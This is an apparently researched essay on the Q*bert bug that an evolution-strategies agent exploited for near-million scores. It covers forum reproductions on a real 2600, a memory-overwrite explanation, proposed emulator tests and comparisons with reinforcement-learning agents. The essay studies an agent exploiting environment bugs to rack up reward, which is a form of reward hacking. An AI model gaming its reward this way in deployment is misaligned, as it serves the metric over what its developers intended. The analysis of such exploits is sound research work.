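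The agent played the original 2600 program inside an emulator, but press descriptions of the experiment made this unclear. The Verge mentioned desktop ports of old Atari games, Knight mentioned a PC port, and the BBC mentioned "an updated version of the game", which baffled at least one AtariAge member. An anonymous Slashdot commenter concluded that the bug existed only in the "bad port" used for the AI, which would be a reasonable worry if the team had used a version of Q*bert rewritten for the PC.

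On 1 March 2018, in the thread begun by mckafka99, R.Cade wrote that he had tried moving after completing the level and couldn't. He also wondered whether an emulator bug was responsible. He doesn't say how he had finished the pyramid or what machine he used, so his failure shows only that moving the stick at the end of a round isn't enough by itself to trigger the glitch.

Others in the thread proposed conditions he might have missed. CapitanClassic suggested pressing opposite directions at the same time. The agent can't have done this, because none of the six moves ALE offers for Q*bert combines opposite directions. carlsson wondered whether being on the last life mattered, perhaps because the game then overwrites some location in memory. The Freiburg researchers also thought lost lives might matter. This idea is hard to dismiss because nobody in either thread reports trying the agent's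 pattern with all the lives intact.

### Two players who remembered it

Two members of the forum said they had seen the effect on real hardware long before. Mr SQL wrote a single sentence, with no details that anyone could check, saying he had seen "this mode" once and wasn't sure how he had triggered it.

FujiSkunk gave much more detail on 2 March. He could never trigger the glitch consistently, but it happened often enough to convince him that it was a bug in the game and not a random hardware fault. He connected it with moving the joystick while the game was still adding the end-of-round bonus. He was "pretty sure" that Coily had to be on the board at the end of the round, and he doubted that the number of lives mattered.

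His account of how he found it is believable. He used to tug on the joystick at the end of a round so that he could move as soon as the next one started, before the enemies appeared. Sometimes Q*bert jumped off the bottom of the pyramid instead, and the next level began in a very different colour. He always died before he could exploit the glitch, and he doesn't think he ever noticed the extra points.

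The agent's video could have shaped FujiSkunk's memory, since he wrote after it appeared. He also identified the two effects as the same without having himself seen the score climb, the feature that made the agent's run famous. But the video can't have given him the next level's colour, because the agent stayed on the first pyramid in its successful run. His account also names conditions another player could test, which invented or confused memories often don't.

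These recollections bear on the widespread press claim that no human had found the glitch. The BBC reported that no human player was believed to have uncovered the tricks the program used. The headline of Leswing's *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game* went further, adding "in a way no human ever has". The Verge wrote more cautiously that the exploit didn't seem to be one any human had discovered.

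If FujiSkunk is right, people had seen the glitch but not learned to use it. Neither he nor Mr SQL points to anything written down before 2018, so the agent's run may well be the first documented case. The BBC's claim that the tricks were undiscovered is weaker for the baiting loop, because players already knew a closely related trick. FujiSkunk described luring Coily to the top cube and jumping off as he arrives. The player doesn't lose a life, and he says it works every time.

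### The reproduction

Such testimony could make a game bug more plausible, but settling the matter took a deliberate attempt to reproduce the behaviour. jaybird3rd had called for one in both threads, asking whether a human player could do it on a real 2600.

On 28 March gsampson35 replied to R.Cade's old post with "It's been found." George Phillips asked for details, and on 2 April gsampson35 said he had a YouTube video of himself doing it on his own console. He followed the pattern the AI had found, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. Q*bert could move only on the bottom two rows. Phillips posted a link to the moment just before the bug begins, 86 seconds into a video, for anyone who wanted to look for the cause in the game's code.

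The Atari Compendium gives a fuller account, under the name "Glitched pyramid". It credits Scott Stilphen, Glen Sampson (presumably gsampson35) and the three Freiburg researchers. According to this entry, a player who repeats the agent's exact sequence of moves gets a different result. A red Coily appears, the "empty" pyramid round ends, and the next round begins normally. This happens both on a real console with a cartridge and in Stella. The player can stay on the pyramid by pausing slightly before the first jump after completing the round.

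The Compendium also qualifies what gsampson35 wrote about the bottom two rows. Q*bert can climb higher if he jumps while the blinking cube under him is blue. He can also escape by jumping onto the disc that remains at the lower left, which carries him to the top. A black Coily and garbled graphics appear there, and the round resets. The player can then continue with an ordinary game.

| What the player does | Where | What happens |
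|---|---|---|
| The trained agent plays | Stella inside ALE | In 8 of 30 episodes the score climbs to nearly a million |
| Repeats the agent's exact moves | Console or Stella | A red Coily appears and the round ends |
| Follows the pattern, pauses briefly, then moves | gsampson35's console | The round stays open |
| Takes the remaining disc from the glitched pyramid | Not stated | A black Coily appears and the round resets |

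This is better evidence than anything that came before it, but it has gaps. gsampson35's posts don't give the model of his console, the edition of his cartridge or the number of attempts he needed, and a video of a game can't by itself prove what machine is producing the picture. However, he published the method, and anyone with the cartridge could easily try it. The Compendium gives much more detail than his posts, and some of those details, such as the blue cube and the disc, seem to come from further play.

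The method also fits what FujiSkunk had written almost four weeks earlier. In both accounts, the player moves the joystick just after completing the round. FujiSkunk remembered Q*bert going over the edge, which could easily happen if he can move only near the bottom of the pyramid at first and the player tugs on the stick without knowing what is going on.

Neither gsampson35's posts nor the Compendium's entry gives the scoring rate on a console. Comparing that rate with the agent's would help show whether the two effects are the same. The agent gained about 39 points per decision, or nearly 600 a second. At the agent's rate, a player who triggered the glitch on a console would gain 100,000 points in a little under three minutes.

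Even without that measurement, the reproduction shows that the glitch also occurs outside the emulator. If a player can finish the pyramid on a 2600 and stay on it, then Hampton's program must allow this. ALE's code for reading the score and lives can't be responsible, since a console doesn't run it. A defect in one console is also an unlikely cause, because the effect appears in Stella too.

Stella may still have reproduced parts of the agent's run incorrectly. Even if the bug is in the game itself, the emulator could change how easy it is to reach or how long it lasts.

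### Why the agent's moves give a different result

The red Coily is hard to explain. The agent made a series of moves and stayed on the pyramid, but people who made the same moves did not stay there for long, even though the game's program is supposed to be the same in both cases. All the explanations below are conjecture, because neither the forum threads nor the Compendium includes a frame-by-frame comparison of the two runs.

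The discrepancy may be smaller than it sounds. The Compendium could be using "exact sequence of moves" to mean the order of the hops and not their timing. Someone copying a video can see Q*bert hop, but not the frame on which the joystick moved. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let the agent change its move only every fifteenth of a second, and it could choose to do nothing. If the agent waited briefly after the last cube, a person who copied the hops without the wait would get the red Coily, and a person who added a pause would be restoring part of the original run. The entry calls the pause "the difference between them", which is compatible with this reading.

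If so, the pause probably doesn't have to be exact to the frame, because gsampson35 timed it by hand and few people can reliably hit a single sixtieth of a second. But he may have needed many attempts, and FujiSkunk's trouble repeating the glitch suggests that there isn't much room for error. Knowing how many times gsampson35 tried would help show how precise the timing must be.

Alternatively, the old emulator inside ALE may have had a small fault. The Compendium's replay gave the same result on a console and in Stella, but the agent's run, which used a much older version of Stella, differed. stephena guessed on the forum that it was a 3.x version, but a version file in the copy of ALE's code at Docs.rs, last edited by someone using the same name, gives 2.4.2 and dates from August 2007. If this version ran some event a frame early or late, the agent could have met the right conditions without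 the pause that a player needs on real hardware.

This is only a suspicion, because the copy at Docs.rs may not match the build used in Freiburg. *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*, a post by an ALE maintainer about the 2021 release, explains that Gym had relied on its own fork of ALE, which lagged behind the official version. The most direct test would be to record the trained network's joystick inputs frame by frame in its original software, then replay them in a current version of Stella from the same starting state.

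Random numbers could also make the two runs differ. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that 2600 programmers often had a game draw a new pseudo-random number on every frame, including during the title screen. The seed was fixed, but players never started at exactly the same moment, so each one got a different game. They also tested an agent that had memorised sequences of moves, adding between 0 and 499 idle moves at the start of the game. Its score changed in all 61 games except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way.

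If Q*bert worked like this, a person replaying the agent's moves by hand would face the same problem. But in the Freiburg results, most of the trained Q*bert networks got identical scores in every test episode, which would be hard to explain if the random idle starts changed how the enemies behaved. A replay with different random numbers would also tend to fail well before the last cube, when a ball or Coily turned up in the wrong place, whereas the Compendium describes a replay that finishes the pyramid and differs only afterwards.

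The maintainer's post also describes a related problem: until version 0.7, some games in ALE seeded their random numbers from the state of the console, which the software did not fully control. This affected about 20% of the supported games to some degree. The post doesn't name Q*bert, and the same run of identical scores suggests that it was probably not affected.

The result may depend on the edition of the game. According to the same post, ALE's developers had never given strict guidance on which copies of a game researchers should use, and editions for different regions can differ subtly. Neither the Freiburg paper nor gsampson35 identifies the copy of Q*bert used. If editions time the end of a round differently, the same moves could lead to different results.

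ALE's Q*bert code looks like a less likely explanation. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list "Fixed termination issues in Q*Bert" under version 0.6.0, released on 1 December 2017, without describing the problem. Gym's version of ALE lagged behind, so the Freiburg team may have trained on code without the fix. But termination code decides when an episode ends. A fault in it could have ended a run too early or too late, but could not have made a red Coily appear or kept him away.

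## What the game's memory suggests about the cause

Reproducing the glitch on a console showed that the fault is in Hampton's program, but not what the fault is. In August 2018 a forum member, kisrael, wondered in mckafka99's thread whether someone could track down the trigger, and nobody there replied. On 25 July 2020 another member, ChildOfCv, revived LS650's thread with an explanation based on where the game keeps its variables. It seems to be the only detailed explanation published.

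### How one variable can overwrite another

Everything that changes during a game of Q*bert, such as the score, the lives and the positions of the creatures, has to fit in the console's 128 bytes of working memory. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255 and has an address. *Atari 2600 Specifications* gives the addresses as $80 to $FF, where the dollar sign marks a hexadecimal (base 16) number. In decimal, they run from 128 to 255. The game's variables share this space with the stack, where the processor keeps temporary values.

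A program usually stores a list at consecutive addresses. In nanochess' *Video Chess disassembled and commented*, for example, the chessboard occupies $80 to $BF, one byte per square. If the squares are numbered from 0 to 63, the program finds square n by adding n to $80. The processor doesn't check that n is on the board. If a mistake elsewhere produced n = 64, the program would use $C0, the first byte after the board, and writing there would replace whatever the game had stored.

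A programmer can prevent this by testing n first. On the 2600's processor, comparing a number with a limit and branching on the result takes four bytes of code. Hampton was trying to fit his game into 4 kilobytes, so he had a reason to leave out checks that looked unnecessary.

### ChildOfCv's explanation

According to ChildOfCv, Q*bert has a list of horizontal positions for drawing the objects that come down the pyramid. In *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*, a thread begun by ankesh (2019), SpiceWare explained that the 2600 has no registers for the X and Y locations of moving objects. The program instead has to switch each object on and off as the television draws the right lines. Storing a horizontal position for each row of the pyramid suits this method.

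The list leaves out the top row, because falling objects first land on the second. If each of the other five rows has one byte, the list runs from $CB to $CF, and the address for row r is

address(r) = $C9 + r.

ChildOfCv places the countdown for the round bonus at $D0, immediately after the list. The pyramid has no row 7, but the formula would give that row the address $C9 + 7 = $D0. If the program assigned an object to row 7, it would write the object's position over the countdown.

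Coily could get there because of a fault in the way he moves. A counter runs down through his 14 animation states. At state 7 the program sets his target square by comparing his position with Q*bert's. If Q*bert is below him, it adds one to Coily's target row, and otherwise it subtracts one. At state 0 it moves him to the target. Coily stays still while the counter is above 14, so the game freezes him by setting it to 32 at the end of a round and to a high value when Q*bert catches the green ball.

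Coily jumps two squares at once if the game freezes him after state 7 but before state 0. By then the game has changed his target but hasn't moved him, so when the counter passes 7 again, the program changes the target a second time before he jumps. ChildOfCv notes that players sometimes see this double step, typically after a green ball.

In the agent's game, the round ended with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above him. The table shows what follows from that position under ChildOfCv's rules.

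| Event | Coily's counter | Coily's row | Target row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program sees Q*bert below Coily | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Q*bert completes the pyramid | Set to 32 | 5 | 6 |
| The program again sees Q*bert below Coily | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Coily moves | 0 | 7 | 7 |

From then on, the program keeps writing Coily's horizontal position to $D0. The countdown never reaches zero, so the round doesn't end and the game keeps awarding the bonus.

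ChildOfCv called this "just theory at the moment" and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that showed the memory. ChildOfCv presented the countdown's address and the 14 states as facts about the game, but included no code to support them, and described the double step into row 7 as a guess. ChildOfCv asked for a saved state from a game with the glitch, but nobody in the thread supplied one.

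No later confirmation or public disassembly of Q*bert seems to exist. The tool-assisted run discussed in TASVideoAgent's thread on the TASVideos forum is of Q*bert for the Nintendo Entertainment System, which is a different program. A tool-assisted run of the version with the glitch, built frame by frame on an emulator, would have recorded the exact inputs.

### What the explanation gets right

The explanation accounts for the glitch's two main features, the unfinished round and the endless points, with a single overwritten byte. It also fits FujiSkunk's recollection that Coily had to be on the board when the round ended. It explains why Coily can be heard but not seen on the glitched pyramid, because ChildOfCv says the game plays his sound when it chooses his next square, not when he moves.

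It would also make the glitch sensitive to timing, as the agent's 22 failures suggest. Q*bert has to complete the pyramid in the short interval between Coily's decision and his move.

Comparing scoring rates can test whether the glitch is just the normal bonus failing to stop, without access to the game's memory. If it is, points should arrive during the glitch at the same rate as at the end of any other round. The agent gained nearly 600 points a second, so the game should take a little over five seconds to add the usual bonus of 3,100. If it adds the bonus much faster or slower, something else must be producing the points in the glitch.

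Coily also has to reach row 7 before the five-second countdown runs out. If his counter goes from 32 to 0 in that time, each state can last at most about ten frames. If the counter always runs at the same speed, an ordinary hop of 14 states would then take no more than 2.3 seconds. A recording of a normal round could be used to check both figures.

### What it leaves unexplained

The joystick has no obvious role in this explanation, although FujiSkunk was confident that moving it during the bonus had something to do with the glitch. Once Coily is in row 7, the bonus should continue whether Q*bert jumps or not, so a player who finished the pyramid in the right position and then put the joystick down should also get the glitch. That makes it harder to explain why so few people noticed it in 35 years, since a player with Coily close behind must often have finished a round in the bottom row.

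The pause before the first jump is easier to explain, although ChildOfCv doesn't discuss it. Q*bert has to be below Coily when the program makes its second decision. If he jumps up to row 5 too soon, the program subtracts one from Coily's target instead of adding one, and Coily stays on the pyramid. Waiting would prevent this. But if this is why the pause matters, a player who jumps too soon should see the round end normally, and the Atari Compendium describes a red Coily appearing first.

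The red Coily could be the missing snake coming back. If he returned to a real row, the program would stop overwriting $D0, the countdown would finish and the round would end, as it does when the red Coily appears. However, the explanation doesn't account for his colour, and ChildOfCv argues that Coily can never leave row 7, because the game uses screen positions to choose his direction and has no vertical position for him in that row.

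This is probably the weakest step. A processor that looks up a height beyond the end of a list still reads some number there and can compare it with Q*bert's height. Under the rule ChildOfCv describes, Coily should then move to row 6 or row 8. His continuing sound implies that the program is still making these decisions. Some other part of the code may keep him in row 7, but the post doesn't identify it.

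The reset at the top of the pyramid, with its black Coily and garbled graphics, is also unexplained. Overwritten memory often garbles graphics, and the list has no entry for the top row, so a related fault is possible. But players regularly lure Coily to the top cube in normal play, so the program must be able to draw him there. ChildOfCv doesn't explain why that would fail on the glitched pyramid, or why Q*bert can climb past the bottom two rows only from a blue cube.

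The explanation also gives lost lives no role, which agrees with FujiSkunk's doubts about them and conflicts with carlsson's suggestion about the last life.

### How to test it

The most direct test is to record the byte at $D0 during the glitch, which ALE makes possible. The Farama Foundation's page for Q*bert lists an option that returns the console's memory as 128 numbers instead of a picture. The memory starts at $80 (128 in decimal) and the countdown is at $D0 (208), so the countdown should be entry 80, counting from zero.

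An experimenter should first record entry 80 at the end of an ordinary round. If the entry doesn't count down to zero as the game adds the bonus, ChildOfCv has the wrong address or was looking at a different edition of the game. The experimenter should then run the trained Freiburg network, which Chrabaszcz has published, until the glitch appears. The network plays from the screen image, so the software would also have to save the memory, preferably on every frame rather than only when the agent chooses a move.

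| Entry 80 during the glitch | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Begins to fall, changes abruptly when Coily disappears, and never reaches zero | Strong support for ChildOfCv |
| Stops falling while Coily is still on the pyramid | The countdown is stuck, but Coily's position isn't the cause |
| Reaches zero while the points continue | The explanation is wrong |

Even the result in the top row would not show which part of the program had changed the byte. Stella's *Integrated Debugger*, the manual for the emulator's debugging tool, describes the trapWrite command, which stops the game immediately after any instruction that writes to a chosen address. If the instruction that writes to $D0 during the glitch is the same one that fills in the list of horizontal positions, the program has run past the end of the list.

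The debugger also highlights bytes that have changed, but this would be a poor substitute because it doesn't highlight a byte when the program rewrites the same value. A countdown that the game overwrote on every frame could therefore look untouched.

The experimenter could then change the memory deliberately using *OCAtari* (2023), research software by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues that supports Q*bert. Holding $D0 above zero at the end of an ordinary round, with no Coily on the board, should keep the round open and the bonus running. Moving Coily from row 7 back to row 6 during the glitch should end it. If holding $D0 worked but moving Coily didn't, the countdown would be the right variable, but Coily would not be the cause.

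To move Coily, the experimenter would need to know which byte holds his row. JAXAtari's *RAMStateDeltas* describes a script that shows all 128 bytes after each step and how much each has changed. The right byte should be the one that changes by one whenever Coily hops up or down.

A player could also test this explanation without completing a pyramid. Catching the green ball freezes Coily in the same way as the end of a round does, so it should also be able to send him to row 7. Q*bert would have to catch the ball in the bottom row with Coily just above him, at the right point in Coily's cycle, and stay there until the freeze wore off. Coily should then vanish from the screen while his hopping sound continues. ChildOfCv doesn't describe the code that determines what the overwritten countdown would do in the middle of a round.

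## High Q*bert scores from other learning programs

At least five reinforcement-learning programs have higher average scores on Q*bert than the Freiburg agent, and one of them appeared four months before it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues in Freiburg thought that standard reinforcement learning would have great trouble finding the end-of-round glitch, and they write in their abstract that on some games evolution strategies "learn to exploit the environment and perform much better". Readers could easily conclude that evolution found something reinforcement learning had missed, but the other programs' higher scores are a reason to doubt that.

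### The published averages

Early learning programs played Q*bert about as well as an ordinary person. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) lists scores of 13,455 for a human tester, 13,117 for DQN and 164 for a program that moves at random. A first-level round with no creatures caught is worth 3,625 points, so the human and DQN scores each amount to fewer than four such rounds. OpenCodePapers, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 10,596 for DQN as first published in *Nature*. Its scores for A3C, a 2016 program that learns from several games running in parallel, range from 13,752 to 21,308, depending on the version and the length of training.

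The much higher scores began with QR-DQN, introduced in the 2017 paper. This version of DQN estimates the whole range of scores a move could lead to, not only their average. *IMPALA* (2018) describes a program in which many copies of the game send their experience to one central learner. Ape-X, from *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), stores that experience in a shared memory and gives priority to replaying the moments it had predicted badly. R2D2, from Kapturowski and colleagues' *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is a similar program whose network can remember earlier screens. Agent57 (2020) builds on R2D2 and learns when to explore and when to play for points.

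| Program | First published | Average Q*bert score | Basis of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | October 2017 | 572,510 | Best of the regular tests during training |
| IMPALA | February 2018 | 351,200 | 200 episodes |
| Canonical ES, best run | February 2018 | 263,242 | 30 episodes |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 302,391 | Final test after training |
| R2D2 | 2019 | 408,850 | As listed by OpenCodePapers |
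| Agent57 | March 2020 | 580,328 | As listed by OpenCodePapers |

The figures for QR-DQN, IMPALA, Ape-X and Canonical ES come from tables in the original papers. Those for R2D2 and Agent57 come second-hand from OpenCodePapers, whose numbers match the original tables where the two can be compared.

The averages are not directly comparable, because QR-DQN's 572,510 comes from its best test and doesn't show its usual level. The QR-DQN team stopped training after every million frames to test the program for 500,000 frames. Training lasted 200 million frames, so the reported result was the best of about 200. Each test covered about 2 hours and 19 minutes of play, or fewer than five games if each lasted half an hour.

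IMPALA's average is more reliable because it covers 200 episodes, each starting with 1 to 30 idle moves. But only one version of the program scored that high. A version with three convolutional layers instead of fifteen averaged 18,901, and a single network trained on all 57 Atari games at once averaged 10,717.

Ape-X limited episodes to 50,000 frames, about 14 minutes, during training and used a longer limit in its final test. *Agent57* lists a limit of 30 minutes per episode, up to 30 idle moves at the start and no sticky actions.

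The newest entry in OpenCodePapers' list dates from May 2023. Scores in the list didn't rise steadily as methods improved. MuZero, which also mastered chess and Go, has 72,276 points, and DreamerV2, from 2020, has 94,688. A 2018 program that estimates quantiles, as QR-DQN does, has only 25,750. Something other than general ability seems to separate the programs that scored above 300,000 from the rest.

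### How far "unprecedented" holds

Chrabaszcz and colleagues list among their contributions that Canonical ES found bugs that led to "unprecedented high scores". Their average score was not unprecedented, because QR-DQN's average, public since October 2017, was more than twice as high.

IMPALA's average was also higher, and its paper came out on 5 February 2018, earlier that month than the Freiburg paper. It is a less certain precedent because a revision later that year may have added or changed the Q*bert figure.

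The word fits the Freiburg agent's eight successful episodes better, since they averaged roughly 980,000 points. Even so, this compares individual games with other programs' averages. QR-DQN averaged 572,510, so it must have scored at least that much in one game, and if its scores varied as much as the Freiburg agent's, some could have been close to a million.

### How the programs could have earned their points

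IMPALA's table gives only average scores, which don't show how the program played. It could have scored about 350,000 in every game, or 20,000 in two-thirds of its games and close to a million in the rest, which is what the Freiburg agent scored in its successful episodes. The standard deviation would be close to zero in the first case and about 460,000 in the second.

Skilled play, the baiting loop and the end-of-round glitch are all possible explanations, alone or in combination.

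Skilled play could produce a sudden jump in scores without any bug. Completed rounds earn extra lives, so a program that loses fewer than one life every four rounds would, on average, gain lives faster than it loses them. It could keep playing until the time limit, while a slightly weaker program would run out of lives after a few rounds.

The time limit makes this explanation doubtful for Agent57. To earn 580,328 points at 3,625 a round, it would need 160 rounds in 30 minutes, or one every 11 seconds. According to ChildOfCv, the bonus countdown takes about five seconds. That leaves about six seconds for the roughly 42 hops that a level 5 pyramid needs, or about seven hops a second. If catching creatures earned the program an extra 1,400 points a round, it would need 115 rounds and about four hops a second, which still looks very fast. Timing Q*bert's hops in a recording would show whether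 either rate is possible.

The baiting loop explains Agent57's score even less well. At 500 points per Coily, the program would have to lure one off the pyramid every 1.6 seconds, which leaves hardly any time for the next one to hatch.

The glitch yields points fast enough to explain Agent57's score. The Freiburg agent gained nearly 600 points a second from it, so a half-hour episode could yield about a million. At that rate, Agent57 would reach its average by spending a little over half of its playing time in the glitch. This makes the glitch, or another trick that scores as quickly, the most likely of the three explanations, although the calculation assumes that the listed score comes from games with the 30-minute limit.

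The case for a glitch is weaker for the programs with lower averages. If Ape-X's final test also had a half-hour limit, its 302,391 points would require 83 rounds, or one every 22 seconds. The time left in each round after the bonus is enough for 42 hops at two or three a second, so skilled play is much more plausible.

Ape-X can't have depended on a memorised sequence of exactly timed moves from the start of the game. Its developers also tested it from positions taken from games by human experts, which is usually harder for a program, and its Q*bert score rose from 302,391 to 380,152. Scores rose in only eight of the 57 games tested. Ape-X may have been playing Q*bert well, or it may have learned a trick that works from many different positions.

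### The case for evolution

Chrabaszcz and colleagues give several reasons why evolution strategies might find unusual solutions. These strategies don't clip rewards, they judge a player by its score for the whole episode, their episodes continue after a lost life, and different training runs can end in very different solutions. All of these could have helped the Freiburg agent, but other programs' results suggest that none of them requires evolution.

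Ape-X used reward clipping, which limited every reward to between −1 and 1, and still averaged 302,391. Clipping makes the baiting loop less rewarding, but the glitch remains valuable because it keeps producing points. If the score rises at every decision, a program with clipped rewards receives the maximum reward 15 times a second. If the points arrive 100 at a time, it still receives that reward about six times a second, compared with only once per hop for turning cubes.

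Reinforcement learning can also do without clipping. The network in *Agent57* learns a compressed version of the total it expects to score. If x is that total, the network learns

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x.

Compression reduces a total of 100 to about 9 and a million to about 2,000. A larger total always compresses to a larger number, so the program can still distinguish the glitch from ordinary play.

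Looking ahead could be a more serious difficulty. Reinforcement-learning programs usually discount later rewards by a factor γ for each decision, so a point that arrives n decisions later is worth γⁿ now. With γ = 0.99, a point three seconds away is worth 64% of an immediate one, and a point a minute away is worth about 0.01%. An evolution strategy adds up all the points, regardless of when they arrived.

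How much discounting matters depends on what triggers the glitch. If the player only has to finish the pyramid in the right way and pause before jumping, the points follow within seconds, and ordinary discounting is not much of an obstacle. If the player also has to lose lives much earlier, as the Freiburg researchers suspected, a program with γ = 0.99 would give the later points almost no weight when learning to do this. Agent57 could have learned it more easily, because some of its strategies used γ = 0.9999, at which a point a minute away keeps 91% of its value, and because it didn't treat a lost life as the end of an episode.

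Rare successes matter to both methods. In Canonical ES, a variant that happens to find the glitch ranks first, and the next network moves towards it. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* describes something similar for Ape-X: many players explore to different degrees, and when one finds something promising, the learner uses the shared memory to concentrate on it. Ape-X also had many chances to make such discoveries, since it trained on 22.8 billion frames per game, or about 12 years of continuous play.

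An evolution strategy explores by changing the network itself, so a variant can repeat the same odd behavior for a whole game. DQN and the programs derived from it mostly choose the move with the highest estimated value and replace some of their choices with random ones. One change to a network could make it wait briefly after every completed pyramid, whereas a series of random moves would rarely produce that behavior. This is perhaps the best reason to expect an evolution strategy to find the glitch sooner, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't test it.

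### One success in three runs

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared Canonical ES with another evolution strategy and did not train any reinforcement-learning programs. They write that visual inspection shows significant differences between the solutions the two approaches find, but this observation describes how agents play and does not test which method finds more bugs.

The Q*bert results would be a weak basis for such a conclusion anyway. One of the three reported Canonical ES runs reached the glitch, so the 95% confidence interval for the method's success rate extends from about 1% to 91%. The results don't even show that Canonical ES finds the glitch more often than OpenAI's evolution strategy, which didn't reach it in any of its three runs. If exactly one of the six runs was going to succeed, chance alone would put that run in the Canonical ES group half the time.

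Reinforcement-learning results also vary widely. The QR-DQN team tried a second version that differed only in how it measured small prediction errors. It scored 26,646 on Q*bert, compared with 572,510 for the other version. The change may have caused the difference, or one version may have been lucky. The software library DI-engine lists a best average of 6,000 for its own version of R2D2, compared with 408,850 for the original. That gap could come from the amount of training or from details of the program, so it is hard to predict from a method's name alone whether a run will reach a very high score.

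Other evolutionary methods scored poorly on Q*bert. OpenAI's original result, after one hour of training, was 147.5, slightly below random play. OpenCodePapers lists two more evolutionary programs from June 2018. One, with a network of only a few neurons, scored 1,250, and the other, which evolves short pieces of code, scored 770. All three scores are well below the value of one completed round, so these programs can rarely have finished a pyramid or got far enough to trigger the glitch. Their low scores are therefore only weak evidence against evolution as a way to find it.

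A fair comparison would give Canonical ES and a program such as QR-DQN the same game version, episode limit and number of frames, and let both continue playing after losing a life. Researchers would also have to check for the glitch, since a high score could come from skilled play. They would need more than three runs of each method. If reinforcement learning found the glitch in a third of its runs, the chance of ten runs all missing it would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, so ten failures would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower than a third.

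## Why one behaviour was called a bug and the other a strategy

In February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent "discovers an in-game bug" when the finished round fails to end, but that it "learns" to jump off the pyramid so that Coily follows and dies. They seem to have treated the jump as learned play because of how they thought the lives worked. If the agent loses a life with each jump but the points for the kill earn it a new one, it has found a way to gain points within the rules without running out of lives.

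By July they had changed their account of the lives and now called the loop a known bug. The label therefore depends largely on something anyone with an emulator could check.

### What happens to the life

The February explanation doesn't fit Atari's manual, under which players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. It would fail even under Parker Brothers' rule for another home version, which gives the first extra life only at 6,000 points. If an agent with four lives lost one on every jump, it would earn about 2,000 points from Coily and perhaps 500 from turning cubes before the game ended. The game would have to give a new life for every 500 points to replace the lives lost.

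FujiSkunk, in the thread started by mckafka99, and the Atari Compendium both describe a jump that doesn't make the player lose a life. According to the Compendium, a player can use it to roll the score counter over at 100,000 without leaving the first pyramid. At 500 points each, that takes about 200 Coilys, which would be impossible if the player lost a life for each one.

Both accounts describe a jump to the right from the top cube, but the agent jumped to the left, apparently from the left-hand cube of the second row. The Compendium's entry implies that this jump doesn't use up a life either, but it doesn't describe a test. The February paper provides some indirect evidence, reporting that the agent repeats the cycle "over and over again". If each jump had used up one of its four lives, the agent could have repeated the cycle only four times.

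Watching the lives counter during a single jump would settle the matter.

| Lives counter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Doesn't change | The jump is free, as the July version has it |
| Falls by one, then rises again | The game takes a life and gives it back, as the February version has it |
| Falls by one and stays there | The loop must end after four jumps |

An experimenter would have to read the life counter on every frame, because the agent chooses a move only every four frames and the game could take a life and restore it in between. If the counter did fall and rise again, the points might have earned a new life, or the game might have cancelled the loss when Coily fell.

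Holding the score fixed during the jump would separate these explanations. If the life still came back, the points could not be the reason. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, did something similar in Pitfall!, another 2600 game, by writing to the console's memory at every step to stop a twenty-minute timer from running out. They had to avoid setting the timer to exactly 20:00 or 0:00 because both values had side effects, so changing Q*bert's score might also disturb the game.

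An endless loop contradicts Atari's manual in every possible case. If the fall costs no life, the game breaks the rule that a fall uses up a Q*bert. If the game returns the life after 500 points, it breaks the rule that lives come from completed rounds. The manual could be wrong about the game, but judged against it, the February explanation would also have been evidence of a bug.

### Five tests

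Whether a behaviour breaks a stated rule is one of several tests that researchers could apply.

| Test | End-of-round glitch | Baiting loop |
|---|---|---|
| Does it break a stated rule? | Yes: a completed pyramid should lead to the next one | Yes, if it lasts beyond four jumps |
| Does it occur on the original console? | Yes, according to gsampson35 and the Atari Compendium | Probably, but the players who describe the free jump don't name the machine |
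| Does it depend on the emulator version? | Perhaps in part: the agent's exact moves gave a different result elsewhere | No reported comparison |
| Is there a faulty piece of code? | ChildOfCv proposed one, but nobody has confirmed it | No proposal |
| Would the designer call it intended? | Davis thought it looked wrong, but he didn't write this version | Luring Coily is intended, but nobody seems to have asked Hampton about the free jump |

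The two behaviours differ more in how much people have studied them than in the answers people have found. Hobbyists tried to reproduce and explain the glitch, but the baiting loop attracted little interest, perhaps because players already knew a similar trick.

Running the game on a console or in another version of Stella helps to locate a fault only once someone has decided that there is one. Reading the code would show how the free jump works, but might not show whether it was a mistake. An instruction that skips the loss of a life when Coily follows would look the same whether Hampton had overlooked a case or wanted to reward a daring jump. The manual is the best available evidence of what he intended, and it describes the flying discs as the way to escape Coily.

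Where the free jump works could also hint at whether it was deliberate. Q*bert can hop off the pyramid in 24 ways: upwards from each of the six cubes on the left edge and the six on the right, and in two downward directions from each of the six cubes in the bottom row. The Compendium describes free jumps for only two of these. A deliberate rule would probably apply to every edge, whereas an oversight might affect only a few cubes. A player could try every jump that doesn't land on a disc, with Coily close behind, and note which ones lose a life.

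Players' use of the word "bug" does little to explain the distinction. The Atari Compendium calls both of the agent's behaviours bugs, as well as a single pixel of Q*bert's head that stays on the screen after some jumps. It doesn't use the word for a well-timed hop straight through Coily or a red ball, which looks at least as odd. FujiSkunk called the end-of-round glitch a bug and the free jump an "exploit".

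He described a second exploit, in which the player leads Coily to the top cube and then hops down the pyramid, crossing back and forth over the gap in the middle. Coily chases Q*bert badly in that situation and sometimes jumps off instead of following. The player can repeat this for unlimited points without risking a fall, and it breaks no rule in the manual. Unlimited points alone therefore do not make something a bug.

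### How other studies justified the word

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) reported two faults in Montezuma's Revenge, the game whose treasure-room glitch Supergun had mentioned on the forum. The first was that the score rolled over at a million points, as Toromanoff and colleagues had found in other games. The team patched the software so that the score could keep rising. The second fault stopped an agent on its last life from moving on to the next level. They attributed this fault to ALE because it "does not occur in the original game".

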